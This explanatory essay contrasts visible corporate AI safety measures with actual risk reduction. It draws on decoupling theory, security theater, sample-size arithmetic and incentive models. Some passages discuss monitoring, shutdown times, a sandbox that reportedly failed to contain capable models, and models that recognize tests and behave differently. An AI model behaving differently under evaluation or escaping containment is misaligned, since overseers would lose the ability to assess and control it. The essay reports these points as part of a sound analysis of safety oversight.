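# Legibility versus actual risk reduction in corporate AI safety programs

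## Visible safety measures and the risk they are meant to reduce

A corporate AI safety program consists of the people, rules and technical systems a company uses to try to keep AI from causing harm. Developers of advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these programs to stop people from misusing a model and to stop the model from acting against its instructions. Banks, hospitals and retailers that only use AI run smaller programs, mostly to prevent data leaks, incorrect answers and automated processes that go wrong.

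Much of what these programs produce is easy to show. In early December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House on dates for a set of voluntary commitments. By December 31, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and aim for a meeting of an independent board committee, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A journalist could check most of these steps with a few phone calls, but it is much harder to find out whether they will reduce the harm the companies' models do. The commitments also set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

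Legibility is how easily an outsider, such as a regulator, customer or board member, can see and check something. A safety artifact is a visible product of safety work, such as a committee, policy, certificate, exercise report or purchased software platform. A control is any measure a company adopts to prevent or limit incidents, whether or not it works. Risk reduction is a fall in the probability or severity of harm, compared with what would have happened without the measure. This comparison is needed because when losses fall at every company in the same year, a company's own measures may not have reduced its risk.

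Writers on AI policy often use the word "mitigation" where "control" would be safer. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". It lists 831 of them from 13 policy and research documents, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate whether any of them works. Under the paper's own definition, most of the 831 are therefore only candidate mitigations.

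### What a program contains

The collection is still useful for seeing what experts and governments recommend. Operational processes such as testing, audits and monitoring make up 36% of the 831 measures, governance 30%, disclosure to outsiders 21%, and technical safeguards on models and their infrastructure 12%. These shares don't measure what companies do or what matters most, since a document that splits its advice into many items counts for more than one that states it briefly. A single profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied 203 entries.

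The common controls range from organizational to technical. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe most of them in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare.

| Control | What it consists of | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or board committee | Senior staff or directors who review risks and advise on releases | That it exists, often who sits on it |
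| Frontier safety framework | A developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger | The full text |
| Acceptable-use policy and training | Rules for staff or customers, and courses that teach them | The text, sometimes completion rates |
| System card | A report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards | The full text |
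| Incident-response plan | A procedure for detecting, containing and learning from failures | That it exists, perhaps an outline |
| Red-teaming | People or automated systems attack a model to find its weaknesses | A summary, if the company publishes one |
| Access limits | Identity checks on users, narrow permissions for staff and for AI agents | The rules that customers run into |
| Isolation | A closed computing environment (a "sandbox") in which a model runs, away from other systems | Little |
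| Monitoring | Automated and human review of what models and users do | Little beyond the company's own account |
| Content filter | Software that blocks harmful requests or answers | How it behaves, by trying it |

A large developer uses nearly all of these at once. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the technical safeguards: sandboxes during research, alignment tests (checks on whether a model pursues what its developers intend) and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protections against misuse after release. OpenAI had strengthened these safeguards after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to EconoTimes'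 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

Ordinary companies rely on training and written rules. The insurance broker Gallagher surveyed more than 1,200 businesses and found that 62% had given employees AI training, while 43% had no formal framework for managing AI risk, as Risk & Insurance reported in *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026). Another business survey, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*, found that 64% of organizations had an acceptable-use policy and actively told employees about it, but only 44% had procedures for responding to an AI incident. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which if anything probably make companies look better prepared than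 they are.

### Four things a company can report

Claims about a safety control become less legible to outsiders as they get closer to risk reduction. A company can report that a control exists, that staff carry it out, that it works when tested, or that it reduced harm. People tend to confuse these claims, which require very different evidence. An outsider can confirm that a control exists by reading a document, but needs internal records or interviews to confirm that staff carry it out, and access to the running system to test it. Showing that the control reduced harm requires comparing the company with similar companies that lack it.

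An AI incident-response plan sets out who does what when an AI system fails or comes under attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives examples of steps that a company using AI might take, such as cutting off a compromised integration, disabling the affected application and coordinating with the supplier.

A company can easily show that a safety measure exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, states that the company maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and outlines the plan's stages. Automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press may raise an alarm. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams contain the incident and look for its root cause, and the company checks whether the law requires it to notify the authorities.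 The outline is sensible, but it includes no count of past incidents and no response times, so a reader learns only that the plan exists and roughly what is in it.

Evidence of what staff do during an incident would be timestamps on alerts, severity ratings, and reviews that led to repairs. OpenAI writes that it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", so its plan allows for many reviews or none. Public reporting schemes often accept assertions on such points without evidence. The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, has a voluntary reporting framework in which developers answer questions about their risk management, including whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes one developer's one-word answer to that question, "yes".

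A more demanding rubric appears in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates emergency-response capacity from sources such as official websites and investigation reports. Its indicators include whether a plan covers AI, whether anyone has held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, whether responders have handled actual incidents, and whether reviews or improvements followed. That gets beyond the existence of a document. It still counts activities, and an exercise that went badly scores the same as one that went well. (Whether exercises lower losses is a separate question, on which insurers' claims records have some bearing.)

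Instead of counting safety activities, a company can stage a failure and measure how long its staff take to stop the system. Few companies seem to do this. ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related fields. Only 12% said that their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Although these are the people one would expect to know, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. *The AI Security Gap*, ISACA's commentary on the poll, warns that an organization may be less resilient than its paperwork suggests if nobody can quickly establish who has the authority to stop a process and how fast they can do it.

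OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI also designed the system to stop model output if the system itself goes down. The 35-second figure is far more informative than a statement that a shutdown procedure exists, but it excludes the time taken to notice a misbehaving model and decide to intervene. If those steps take a day, the 35 seconds hardly matter. A good test of the whole plan would measure the time from the start of a simulated failure until the model's output stops.

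Even an excellent test result does not show that harm fell. Drills may not closely resemble real incidents, or the company may rarely face the kind of failure that the plan handles well. An incident-response plan takes effect only after something has gone wrong, so it may reduce the harm from each incident without reducing the number of incidents. To detect that benefit, a study would have to measure losses or count only incidents that grew past some threshold of seriousness.

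### Why a fall in harm is hard to show

Suppose researchers choose the threshold and want to know whether incident-response plans keep small failures from becoming serious ones. This is hard to measure because serious incidents are rare. Most companies will have none in a given year, with or without a plan. Researchers also cannot observe how a company with a plan would have fared in the same year without one. If an engineer shuts down a faulty agent at noon, for example, nobody can observe the damage it would have done by evening.

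Years without a serious incident are weak evidence that a company's safety plan works. If a company's chance of a serious incident is 2% a year, it has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one. If a good plan cuts the risk to 1% a year, that chance rises to 90%. Someone who initially gave the plan a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 53% after ten years without a serious incident.

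The remedy is to compare many companies. Let p₁ be the yearly incident rate in the comparison group, which has no plan, and p₂ the rate in the group with one. A standard approximation for the number of firm-years needed in each group (one company observed for one year is one firm-year) is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The researchers choose the two z values according to how much error they will tolerate. With z₁ = 1.96, a plan that does nothing will produce a false positive 5% of the time. With z₂ = 0.84, the study has 80% power, meaning it will detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five. To detect a halving from 2% to 1%, the study needs 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 firm-years in each group. That is roughly 925 companies followed for five years, half of them with a plan. Collecting the same number of firm-years from only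 the six companies that made commitments to the White House would take about 770 years.

The answer is very sensitive to what one hopes to detect.

| Yearly rate without the control | Yearly rate with it | Firm-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 40% | 20% | 80 |

A control that prevents a fifth of incidents would be well worth having, but detecting its effect takes more than seven times as much data as detecting the effect of one that prevents half. The bottom row shows why researchers like to count near misses and minor failures, which happen often enough to study. Relying on those counts requires the further assumption that whatever reduces the minor events also reduces the serious ones.

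These figures are also optimistic. The formula treats firm-years as independent, but many companies buy AI from the same few suppliers, and one faulty model could hit hundreds of customers in the same week. The formula also assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. Companies that write incident-response plans are probably better run in other ways, so good management could create a misleading link between the plans and incident rates, a problem called confounding. Random assignment solves that problem, but few companies would agree to it. Good monitoring also helps a company find incidents it used to miss, so its recorded rate may rise while its real rate falls.

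Counting incidents is not a workable way to test whether safety measures reduce the gravest harms. In both the 2%-to-1% row and the row with rates a tenth as high, the study observes about 70 incidents across the two groups. OpenAI's governance framework concerns risks such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and no one can wait for 70 such incidents. Bengio and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical risk thresholds despite similar limits, whereas frontier safety frameworks typically do not. They call the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain and consider it too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws will affect actual risk outcomes.

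One substitute is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats such cases as an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. A safety case lets a developer judge risk from test results and system design without waiting for accidents. It is only as good as the tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

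### Legible and effective are separate properties

Sociologists and economists have theories of why firms favor what they can show, but a control's visibility does not determine whether it works. Some visible controls work and others do not, and the same is true of less visible ones.

Content filters are fairly legible, since anyone with an account can try to get past them. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although some attacks defeat them. By contrast, "unlearning", a training method for suppressing dangerous knowledge, is neither visible to outsiders nor protective when a developer applies it without announcing it and a little further training brings the knowledge back.

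A red-team report with no findings looks good in a system card, but the model is as dangerous as it was before the testing. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

Some safety measures reduce risk but are easy to overlook because they leave little visible evidence. Suppose an engineer at a retailer declines to give an AI agent the password to the payment system. The agent then cannot use that password to send money to the wrong account, whatever instructions it receives or misreads. The decision takes a minute and produces no document, and an auditor would discover it only by checking the agent's permissions.

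## Sociological explanations for measures that mainly show safety

A committee leaves minutes, a membership list and a page on the company's website, unlike an engineer's decision to withhold a password. For about fifty years, sociologists have tried to explain why organizations invest so heavily in committees and similar structures. They point to what people regard as proper, whereas economists point to incentives. The sociologists' evidence comes mostly from schools, banks, factories and employment law. It includes no counts of AI incidents, so applying it to AI companies means arguing by analogy.

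The word "legibility" in this sense comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James C. Scott asked how governments learn about the places they rule. Officials far from a village cannot use all its local arrangements for land, names and measures, so they record only the few features that matter for taxation or conscription. Every administrator has to simplify like this, but it becomes harmful when officials have the power to remake a place to fit their records.

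Scott's best-known example is German forestry. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady revenue from timber, so they reduced each forest to a table of wood volumes. Their successors cleared mixed woodland and planted single species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. The new forests were easy to count, and the first generation of trees grew well. Later generations produced perhaps 20 to 30% less wood, because the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that kept the soil fertile, none of which were recorded in the tables.

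A supplier of AI software faces a milder version of this. If its customers all send a questionnaire that asks about a policy, a committee and a training course, the supplier will probably put more effort into those and less into trimming its agents' permissions, which nobody asked about. But a customer can't remake a company the way a state could replant a forest. Scott also grants that governments need legible records to run welfare programs. His account explains why outsiders want simple evidence, but not why a company would build a structure and then not use it.

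### Structures adopted for legitimacy

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) seeks to explain why organizations have so many departments, rules and programs. The standard explanation was that these coordinate work. But researchers who watched organizations kept finding that staff broke the rules and that managers never carried out many of their decisions, which suggested that formal structure often fails to coordinate work and must exist for some other reason.

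Meyer and Rowan argue that people share beliefs about what a proper organization has, which they call "myths". A myth in their sense may be true, but people take it for granted without checking its results. An organization that adopts the expected structure gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as proper and deserving of support. Legitimacy brings customers, loans and protection from lawsuits, which help the organization survive whether or not the structure improves its work.

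Safety is one of their examples. Companies need safety rules and departments to avoid looking negligent, and "No Smoking" signs serve this purpose "regardless of their enforcement". In another example, firms commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes. Before a failure, the forecasts reassure investors, and after one, they let managers show that they followed a prudent procedure. An AI risk assessment could serve both purposes even if nobody read it.

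The expected structures also cause trouble inside the organization, because general rules fit particular tasks badly, take time to follow and contradict one another. A company could refuse to adopt them and lose support, or admit that they don't work and lose the legitimacy they brought. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations usually keep the structure but separate it from daily work, which they call decoupling. Inspection would expose the gap, so managers avoid it and report activity instead of results. Hospitals, for instance, count the patients they treat and try to ignore cure rates. Outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies also tend to accept credentials at face value, because trust is more stable than constant checking.

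Organizations can do this without acting in bad faith. Meyer and Rowan call the confidence that such ceremony generates "in no way fraudulent", because committed staff often work informally to make up for rules that don't fit. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse overall.

The theory applies less where buyers can judge a product, because the company then has to perform. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers can inspect, with high school graduates, whose education is much harder to discredit. An AI customer can test in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but can't tell whether its developer has lowered the chance of a rare disaster. One would therefore expect the same company to be rigorous about capability and ceremonial about severe risks. The theory gives much less reason to expect ceremony about failures that customers notice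 quickly, such as wrong answers.

Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions but did not test them. Westphal and Zajac did so in *Explaining institutional decoupling*. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, investors wanted large American corporations to show that they had their executives under control. A popular response was to announce a program to buy back the company's own shares. Over six years, some firms bought the shares and others largely did not. Firms were more likely not to follow through when their top executives had power over the board, and when they had learned from experience or contacts that this was possible. Share purchases appear in a company's accounts, so researchers could compare announced purchases with actual ones. There is no comparable public record of how often a safety committee changes a decision.

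Ceremonial measures also spread between organizations. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) gave three reasons why organizations in the same field grow so alike: coercive pressure from bodies they depend on, such as the state; imitation of others when nobody is sure what works; and norms shared by professionals, who train in similar places and move between employers. Frontier safety frameworks could have spread in all three ways. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own.

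Companies also copy measures that work, so similarity alone is poor evidence that they adopted a measure for appearance. DiMaggio and Powell hypothesize that organizations copy more when their goals are ambiguous and the technology is poorly understood. AI safety meets both conditions, which is a reason to doubt that its common practices spread because they were shown to work.

### Two kinds of decoupling

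A policy can fail because people don't follow it or because following it doesn't achieve its goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call the first problem policy–practice decoupling and the second means–ends decoupling. Suppose a retailer requires all employees to take an hour of AI training. If half of them skip it, that is policy–practice decoupling. If everyone attends but still pastes as much customer data into chatbots as before, the retailer has carried out its policy without becoming safer, which is means–ends decoupling.

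Bromley and Powell argue that the gap between means and ends has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. Growing demands for accountability make it harder to leave a policy unused. A company that requires safety training, for example, may be asked for attendance records, but these demands do little to establish whether the training works. Rules that make AI companies more transparent could therefore raise the share of policies that staff carry out without reducing harm.

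When nobody can see whether an activity serves its goal, organizations monitor the activity more closely. According to Bromley and Powell, their internal structures then become more complex, they reform themselves perpetually, and they often divert resources from their core goals. A company that rewrites its AI safety framework every year may be learning or may be caught in this cycle, and outsiders can't easily tell which. It helps to check whether each change responds to a particular failure or test result.

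Companies also differ in whether they intend the gap between policy and practice. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Managers tended to fake compliance deliberately when outsiders knew much less than they did, whereas the gap emerged as managers muddled through when outsiders wanted incompatible things. Disclosure should make faking harder, but an AI company whose customers want fewer refusals and whose regulators want more will still face that conflict after disclosing everything.

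### How courts and auditors come to accept the structures

Decoupling would not last long if outsiders insisted on results, and the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied why courts often don't. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* discusses her 1992 article on the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. It explains that the act banned employment discrimination but never clearly defined "discrimination", so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Edelman found that laws leave companies this freedom when their wording is ambiguous, when they regulate procedures more than results, and when enforcement is weak.

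*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) traces how employers used this freedom. Lawyers and personnel managers told them what the law seemed to require, and employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Managers then recast legal problems as management problems, so they might treat a discrimination complaint as a personality clash. As these structures became familiar, employees came to see them as signs of fair treatment, and employers cited them in court. Judges began to accept their existence as evidence of compliance without asking how well they worked, so the companies subject to the law helped decide what it meant.

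Edelman calls this risk symbolic compliance, in which an organization adopts the structures a rule requires without changing the conduct the rule targets. A grievance procedure can be both symbolic and effective, but a problem arises when a court doesn't check whether it is effective.

In US harassment law, for example, two 1998 Supreme Court decisions gave employers a defense when a supervisor harasses an employee without firing, demoting or similarly penalizing them. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. A written policy and a complaints office can provide much of the evidence the employer needs. Edelman and colleagues later examined 1,024 federal employment decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. The study examined what judges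 wrote and did not measure how much discrimination the structures prevented.

AI law could follow the same path. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI act offered a defense to companies that followed a recognized risk-management framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. The company also had to have found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. The second requirement is the valuable one, because a company can't meet it with documents alone. The outcome would depend largely on whether judges examined the repair as closely as the framework.

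In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread in Britain from company finances to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors cannot watch all of a hospital's work, so they check the hospital's own system for checking it. The hospital responds by producing records that suit an audit. Power calls audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure outsiders even when it is unclear how the records relate to the quality of the work.

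He described two ways auditing can go wrong. An organization may assign the audit to a separate office and carry on as before, which is another case of decoupling. Or the audit may change the work itself, as professionals begin to organize it around what they can document. This second outcome resembles Scott's forestry example.

A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, without an auditor ever trying to break its model, because the certificate covers only the company's management system. Six AI companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors could either review management systems or try to break models. An auditor who tests whether a model's safeguards hold will learn far more about risk than one who confirms that the company reviewed those safeguards on schedule.

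### Safety work and the safety of work

A similar argument about workplace safety offers a practical way to sort AI measures. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", the activities that an organization carries out in the name of safety, from "the safety of work", the prevention of injury. Because the safety of work is extremely hard to measure, organizations rely on evidence of safety work instead.

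Their model has four kinds of safety work. Social safety work affirms that people care about safety. Demonstrated safety work shows outsiders that the organization is safe, and administrative safety work keeps its procedures running. Physical safety work changes the workplace, the tools or the way people do a task. A single activity can belong to several kinds. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) gave the example of a "Take 5", a short pause to look for hazards before starting a job. The pause may prevent an injury, and writing it down lets the worker prove later that they took it.

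The talk also explained why paperwork is a weak way to prevent accidents. Accidents depend on the surroundings, the people nearby, the tools and the way someone does the task. A training session for new workers affects none of these directly. It has to change what people know, which then has to change what they do on site, and either step can fail. Provan had come across a 26-page document on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware store, which few people would probably read before spraying.

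AI measures differ in the same way. In the table, a tabletop exercise is a drill in which staff talk through their response to an imagined incident, and "physical" covers changes to software and networks as well as to buildings.

| Measure | Main kind of safety work | What has to happen before harm falls |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics committee | Social and demonstrated | Its advice changes what the company releases, or how |
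| AI use policy | Administrative and demonstrated | Staff read it, remember it and act differently |
| Tabletop exercise | Administrative and social, and demonstrated once the company circulates a report | Participants find a weakness that someone then fixes, or respond better in a real incident |
| Network restriction that keeps an AI agent off the internet | Physical | Engineers configure it correctly and nobody opens an exception |

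The classification depends on how a company uses a measure. A committee that can block a release, and sometimes does, is much closer to the network restriction than an advisory committee is. Physical measures can also fail, as OpenAI's incident involving Hugging Face showed. The restriction has an advantage because fewer people have to change their behavior for it to work.

Inspectors mostly regulate safety work because they can't observe how safely people normally work. Provan and Rae described roadside crews who repair water systems. Even their own employer has to phone the supervisor to find them, so the crew always knows when a visitor is coming. This argument applies only partly to AI. A network rule doesn't change when an auditor arrives, and software can log every alteration to it. An AI company could show an auditor its actual permissions about as easily as its policy on permissions,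 if it were willing to grant access. But how carefully its staff read overnight alerts is as hard to inspect as the road crew's work.

Rae and Provan don't recommend abolishing safety work that fails to prevent injuries. They argue that without it, an organization could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough about safety, and so could not carry on its main business. They also grant that some safety work makes a big difference to safety, although specific evidence of this is scarce. Their stronger claim, that safety work is "primarily a performance", is an interpretation, since a company may hold an exercise both to impress its board and to find its weak points.

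### Security theater

The security technologist Bruce Schneier popularized the term "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer but do little to protect them. Unlike an unused policy, security theater may be something staff carry out scrupulously. The usual example is airport screening after the September 11, 2001 attacks, which the US government has tested.

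In 2015 ABC News reported that, in tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general's office, undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case an investigator set off an alarm, and the screener who patted them down missed the fake explosive taped to their back. If the 70 attempts were a random sample, the true detection rate was between about 1% and 12%. The department reassigned the screening agency's acting head. In 2017 ABC News reported that screeners failed roughly 80% of the time in a later round of tests.

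These results show that checkpoints perform very badly against skilled attackers, but they are less informative about everyone else. Screeners found 2,653 guns in carry-on bags in 2015, many belonging to passengers who said they had forgotten about them. Screening may also deter some people from trying, which covert tests cannot detect. An AI content filter can similarly stop casual misuse but fail against experts, so its failure rate in a red-team test applies only to the sort of attacker that the red team imitates.

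Ineffective security also uses up money. In 2008 the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller compared the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers in plain clothes on some flights, with hardened cockpit doors. The marshals cost about $900 million a year and the doors about $40 million. Stewart and Mueller assumed that the threat amounted to one attack on the scale of September 11 every ten years, or about 300 deaths a year. They credited the doors with removing 16.67% of that risk and the marshals, who were on at most a tenth of flights, with removing 1.67%. The rest is arithmetic:

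cost per life saved = yearly cost / (300 × share of risk removed)

The estimated cost per life saved is about $180 million for the marshals and $800,000 for the doors. American regulators at the time generally accepted $1 million to $10 million.

These percentages are judgments, because attacks are too rare for anyone to measure them. But the ranking would hold even if they were far off. If the marshals removed as much risk as the doors, each life they saved would still cost $18 million. AI companies without incident data could compare safeguards in the same way, by stating the effect they assume and calculating how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the decision. However, the calculation omits any effect that nobody thought to list. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used a hardened door to lock the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all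 150 people on board.

Schneier defended some security theater in his 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater*, using as his main example a hospital that puts radio tags on newborn babies. Abductions are so rare, about one for every 375,000 births, that the tags can't prevent many. But the tags are cheap, and they calm parents whose fear is much greater than the danger. Tamper-resistant packaging also reassured American shoppers after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982, even though a syringe can get through the packaging.

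On this view, theater is worthwhile when it brings people's feelings closer to the actual risk. This defense works for a bank whose customers worry about a chatbot that has no access to their accounts. It is much harder to apply to the most advanced AI models, because nobody knows the risk of catastrophe well enough to tell whether reassurance corrects the public's fear or misleads people.

### A hypothesis that more regulation means less control

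*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that visible governance can be harmful as well as wasteful. As regulation grows and AI systems become more complex, companies may add formal governance while losing actual control of the systems. The hypothesis is untested, and Frimpong presents it as a theory for other researchers to examine, not as an argument against regulation as such.

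To satisfy regulators, a bank that uses AI to approve loans might divide responsibility among its technology, compliance, legal and data teams, so that none of them can decide alone. It might set up an ethics committee that has no veto. It might also buy the model, and perhaps the compliance software, from vendors who can change their products in ways the bank can't fully observe. When the system goes wrong, staff wait for reviews and worry about liability while it keeps approving loans. Frimpong calls these four mechanisms, in order, authority fragmentation, symbolic governance expansion, externalization of control and authority paralysis. In ordinary decoupling, a useless committee doesn't affect the work, but here it hinders it.

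The explanation is plausible, but parts of the argument are weak. A bank that buys its model from a vendor gives up some control however lightly the state regulates the bank. Regulation might also have the opposite effect and concentrate authority, for example if it required each company to name one person with the power to shut a system down. One of Frimpong's six propositions is nearly true by definition. It predicts inversion at companies that combine extensive formal governance with little concentrated authority, and the listed signs of inversion include that combination.

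### How talk can become practice

Most of these theories treat a gap between words and conduct as stable. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen disputed this in their 2013 paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), *CSR as Aspirational Talk*. They argued that a company cannot set itself a public goal if it may speak only about what it has already achieved. Once a company announces an ideal, employees can appeal to it and critics can quote it. The gap then becomes embarrassing, and the company can end the embarrassment by improving. If critics punish every gap as hypocrisy, companies may simply promise less.

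Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012) found signs of such a process among banks that had adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard from 2003 for financing large projects such as dams and pipelines. Adoption could begin as little more than a gesture, but banks that had presented themselves as responsible lenders found it hard to refuse when activists asked them to act accordingly. Haack and colleagues call this moral entrapment, and the gradual result "creeping commitment". They studied how people inside and outside the banks talked about the standard, which is reasonable evidence that attitudes and procedures changed but doesn't show whether the projects did less harm to rivers or villages.

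Tim Hallett (2010) spent two years observing an American elementary school as its practice came into line with its policy. The school had long endorsed accountability in principle while teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. A new principal began to enforce the official policy, a change Hallett calls recoupling. Teachers lost routines they had relied on, and distress and open conflict followed. The policy took effect because someone with authority inspected the work, which Meyer and Rowan expect organizations to avoid. Hallett studied the turmoil, so his research does not establish that the children learned more. Even when practice matches policy, a gap between means and ends can remain.

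Researchers would have to follow a company over time to tell whether its committee is ceremonial or aspirational, because on either account there may be a large gap between words and conduct at the start. Suppose an AI developer sets up a release committee. If the committee is ceremonial, then three years later it will probably still lack staff and will never have delayed a product the company was eager to sell. Paperwork will increase whenever reporters take an interest, but releases will go ahead as before. If the committee is aspirational, its advice should begin to change releases, and the changes should last after public attention moves on. This should happen soonest at companies whose critics keep quoting their promises.

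Researchers can learn much from what a company does when keeping a promise would hurt its business. A company that considers itself bound will keep the promise anyway, while others will reinterpret or rewrite it. Researchers should also decide in advance when the promise should have been met. Otherwise, someone defending aspirational talk can always reply that practice will catch up later.

The time a company takes to stop a misbehaving AI system would be a good measure to track, since a drill can test it every year. As a company adds committees and policies, that time should stay the same under the ceremony explanation, fall under aspirational talk, and rise under governance inversion. AI systems will also grow more complicated over the same years, which could slow shutdowns regardless of governance, so a fair test would need comparison companies that run similar systems with fewer committees.

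## Economic models of why visible measures pay

Economic models start from what each party gains, and they often produce results similar to the sociologists' without assuming that anyone follows custom. Their assumptions are also spelled out exactly, so readers can change one and see whether the result still holds. This is useful for studying AI companies, because outsiders have little data on how much safety work the companies actually do.

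### Rewarding the work that managers can count

Suppose an AI company asks a safety engineer to write documentation, which a manager can count, and to trim AI agents' permissions, which is work the manager can't easily assess. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a bonus for documentation can be worse than no incentive at all. They assume that how burdensome the engineer finds the work depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided between tasks. They also assume that people do some work willingly without a bonus.

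In a simple version, the engineer is content to work 40 hours a week and finds it increasingly unpleasant to work more or fewer. Let d be the hours spent on documentation, u the hours spent on permissions, and b the bonus in dollars per hour of documentation. The engineer then maximizes:

salary + b × d − (d + u − 40)² / 2

Without a bonus, the engineer works 40 hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the manager can ask for 20 hours on each task. The company then offers a bonus of $2 per hour of documentation. Moving an hour from permissions to documentation earns the engineer $2 for no extra effort, so the engineer moves all 20 hours and stops trimming permissions. Even a bonus of one cent would have this effect. With the $2 bonus, documentation rises to 42 hours, beyond which the engineer would need more than $2 to work another hour. Total work rises by two hours, but the company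 loses all 20 hours on permissions.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best contract of this type is a fixed salary with no bonus if the measured task is worthless without the unmeasured one. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk. If the unmeasured task is useful but not essential, a bonus still leads the worker to stop doing it, but the additional measured work might be worth the loss.

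Patterns in ordinary contracts fit the theory. Commercial construction contracts often include incentives to finish on time, while home remodeling contracts rarely do, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed might get careless work. They also cite research finding that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. These patterns do not directly show that a bonus made anyone neglect unmeasured work, and they could have other explanations. For instance, remodeling plans often change halfway through, which would void a deadline.

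The drop to zero depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes for the person doing them. More generally, when the engineer does some of both tasks, the best bonus has the same sign as:

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder an hour on one task makes an hour on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as hours are added. If the tasks compete strongly enough, the best bonus for measured work is zero or even negative. But C₁₂ can also be negative, which means that work on one task makes the other easier. For example, an engineer who documents an agent's permissions has to list them, and the list makes them easier to trim, so a bonus for documentation also encourages trimming. A company should therefore be more willing to reward records that come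 out of protective work than reports that take time away from it.

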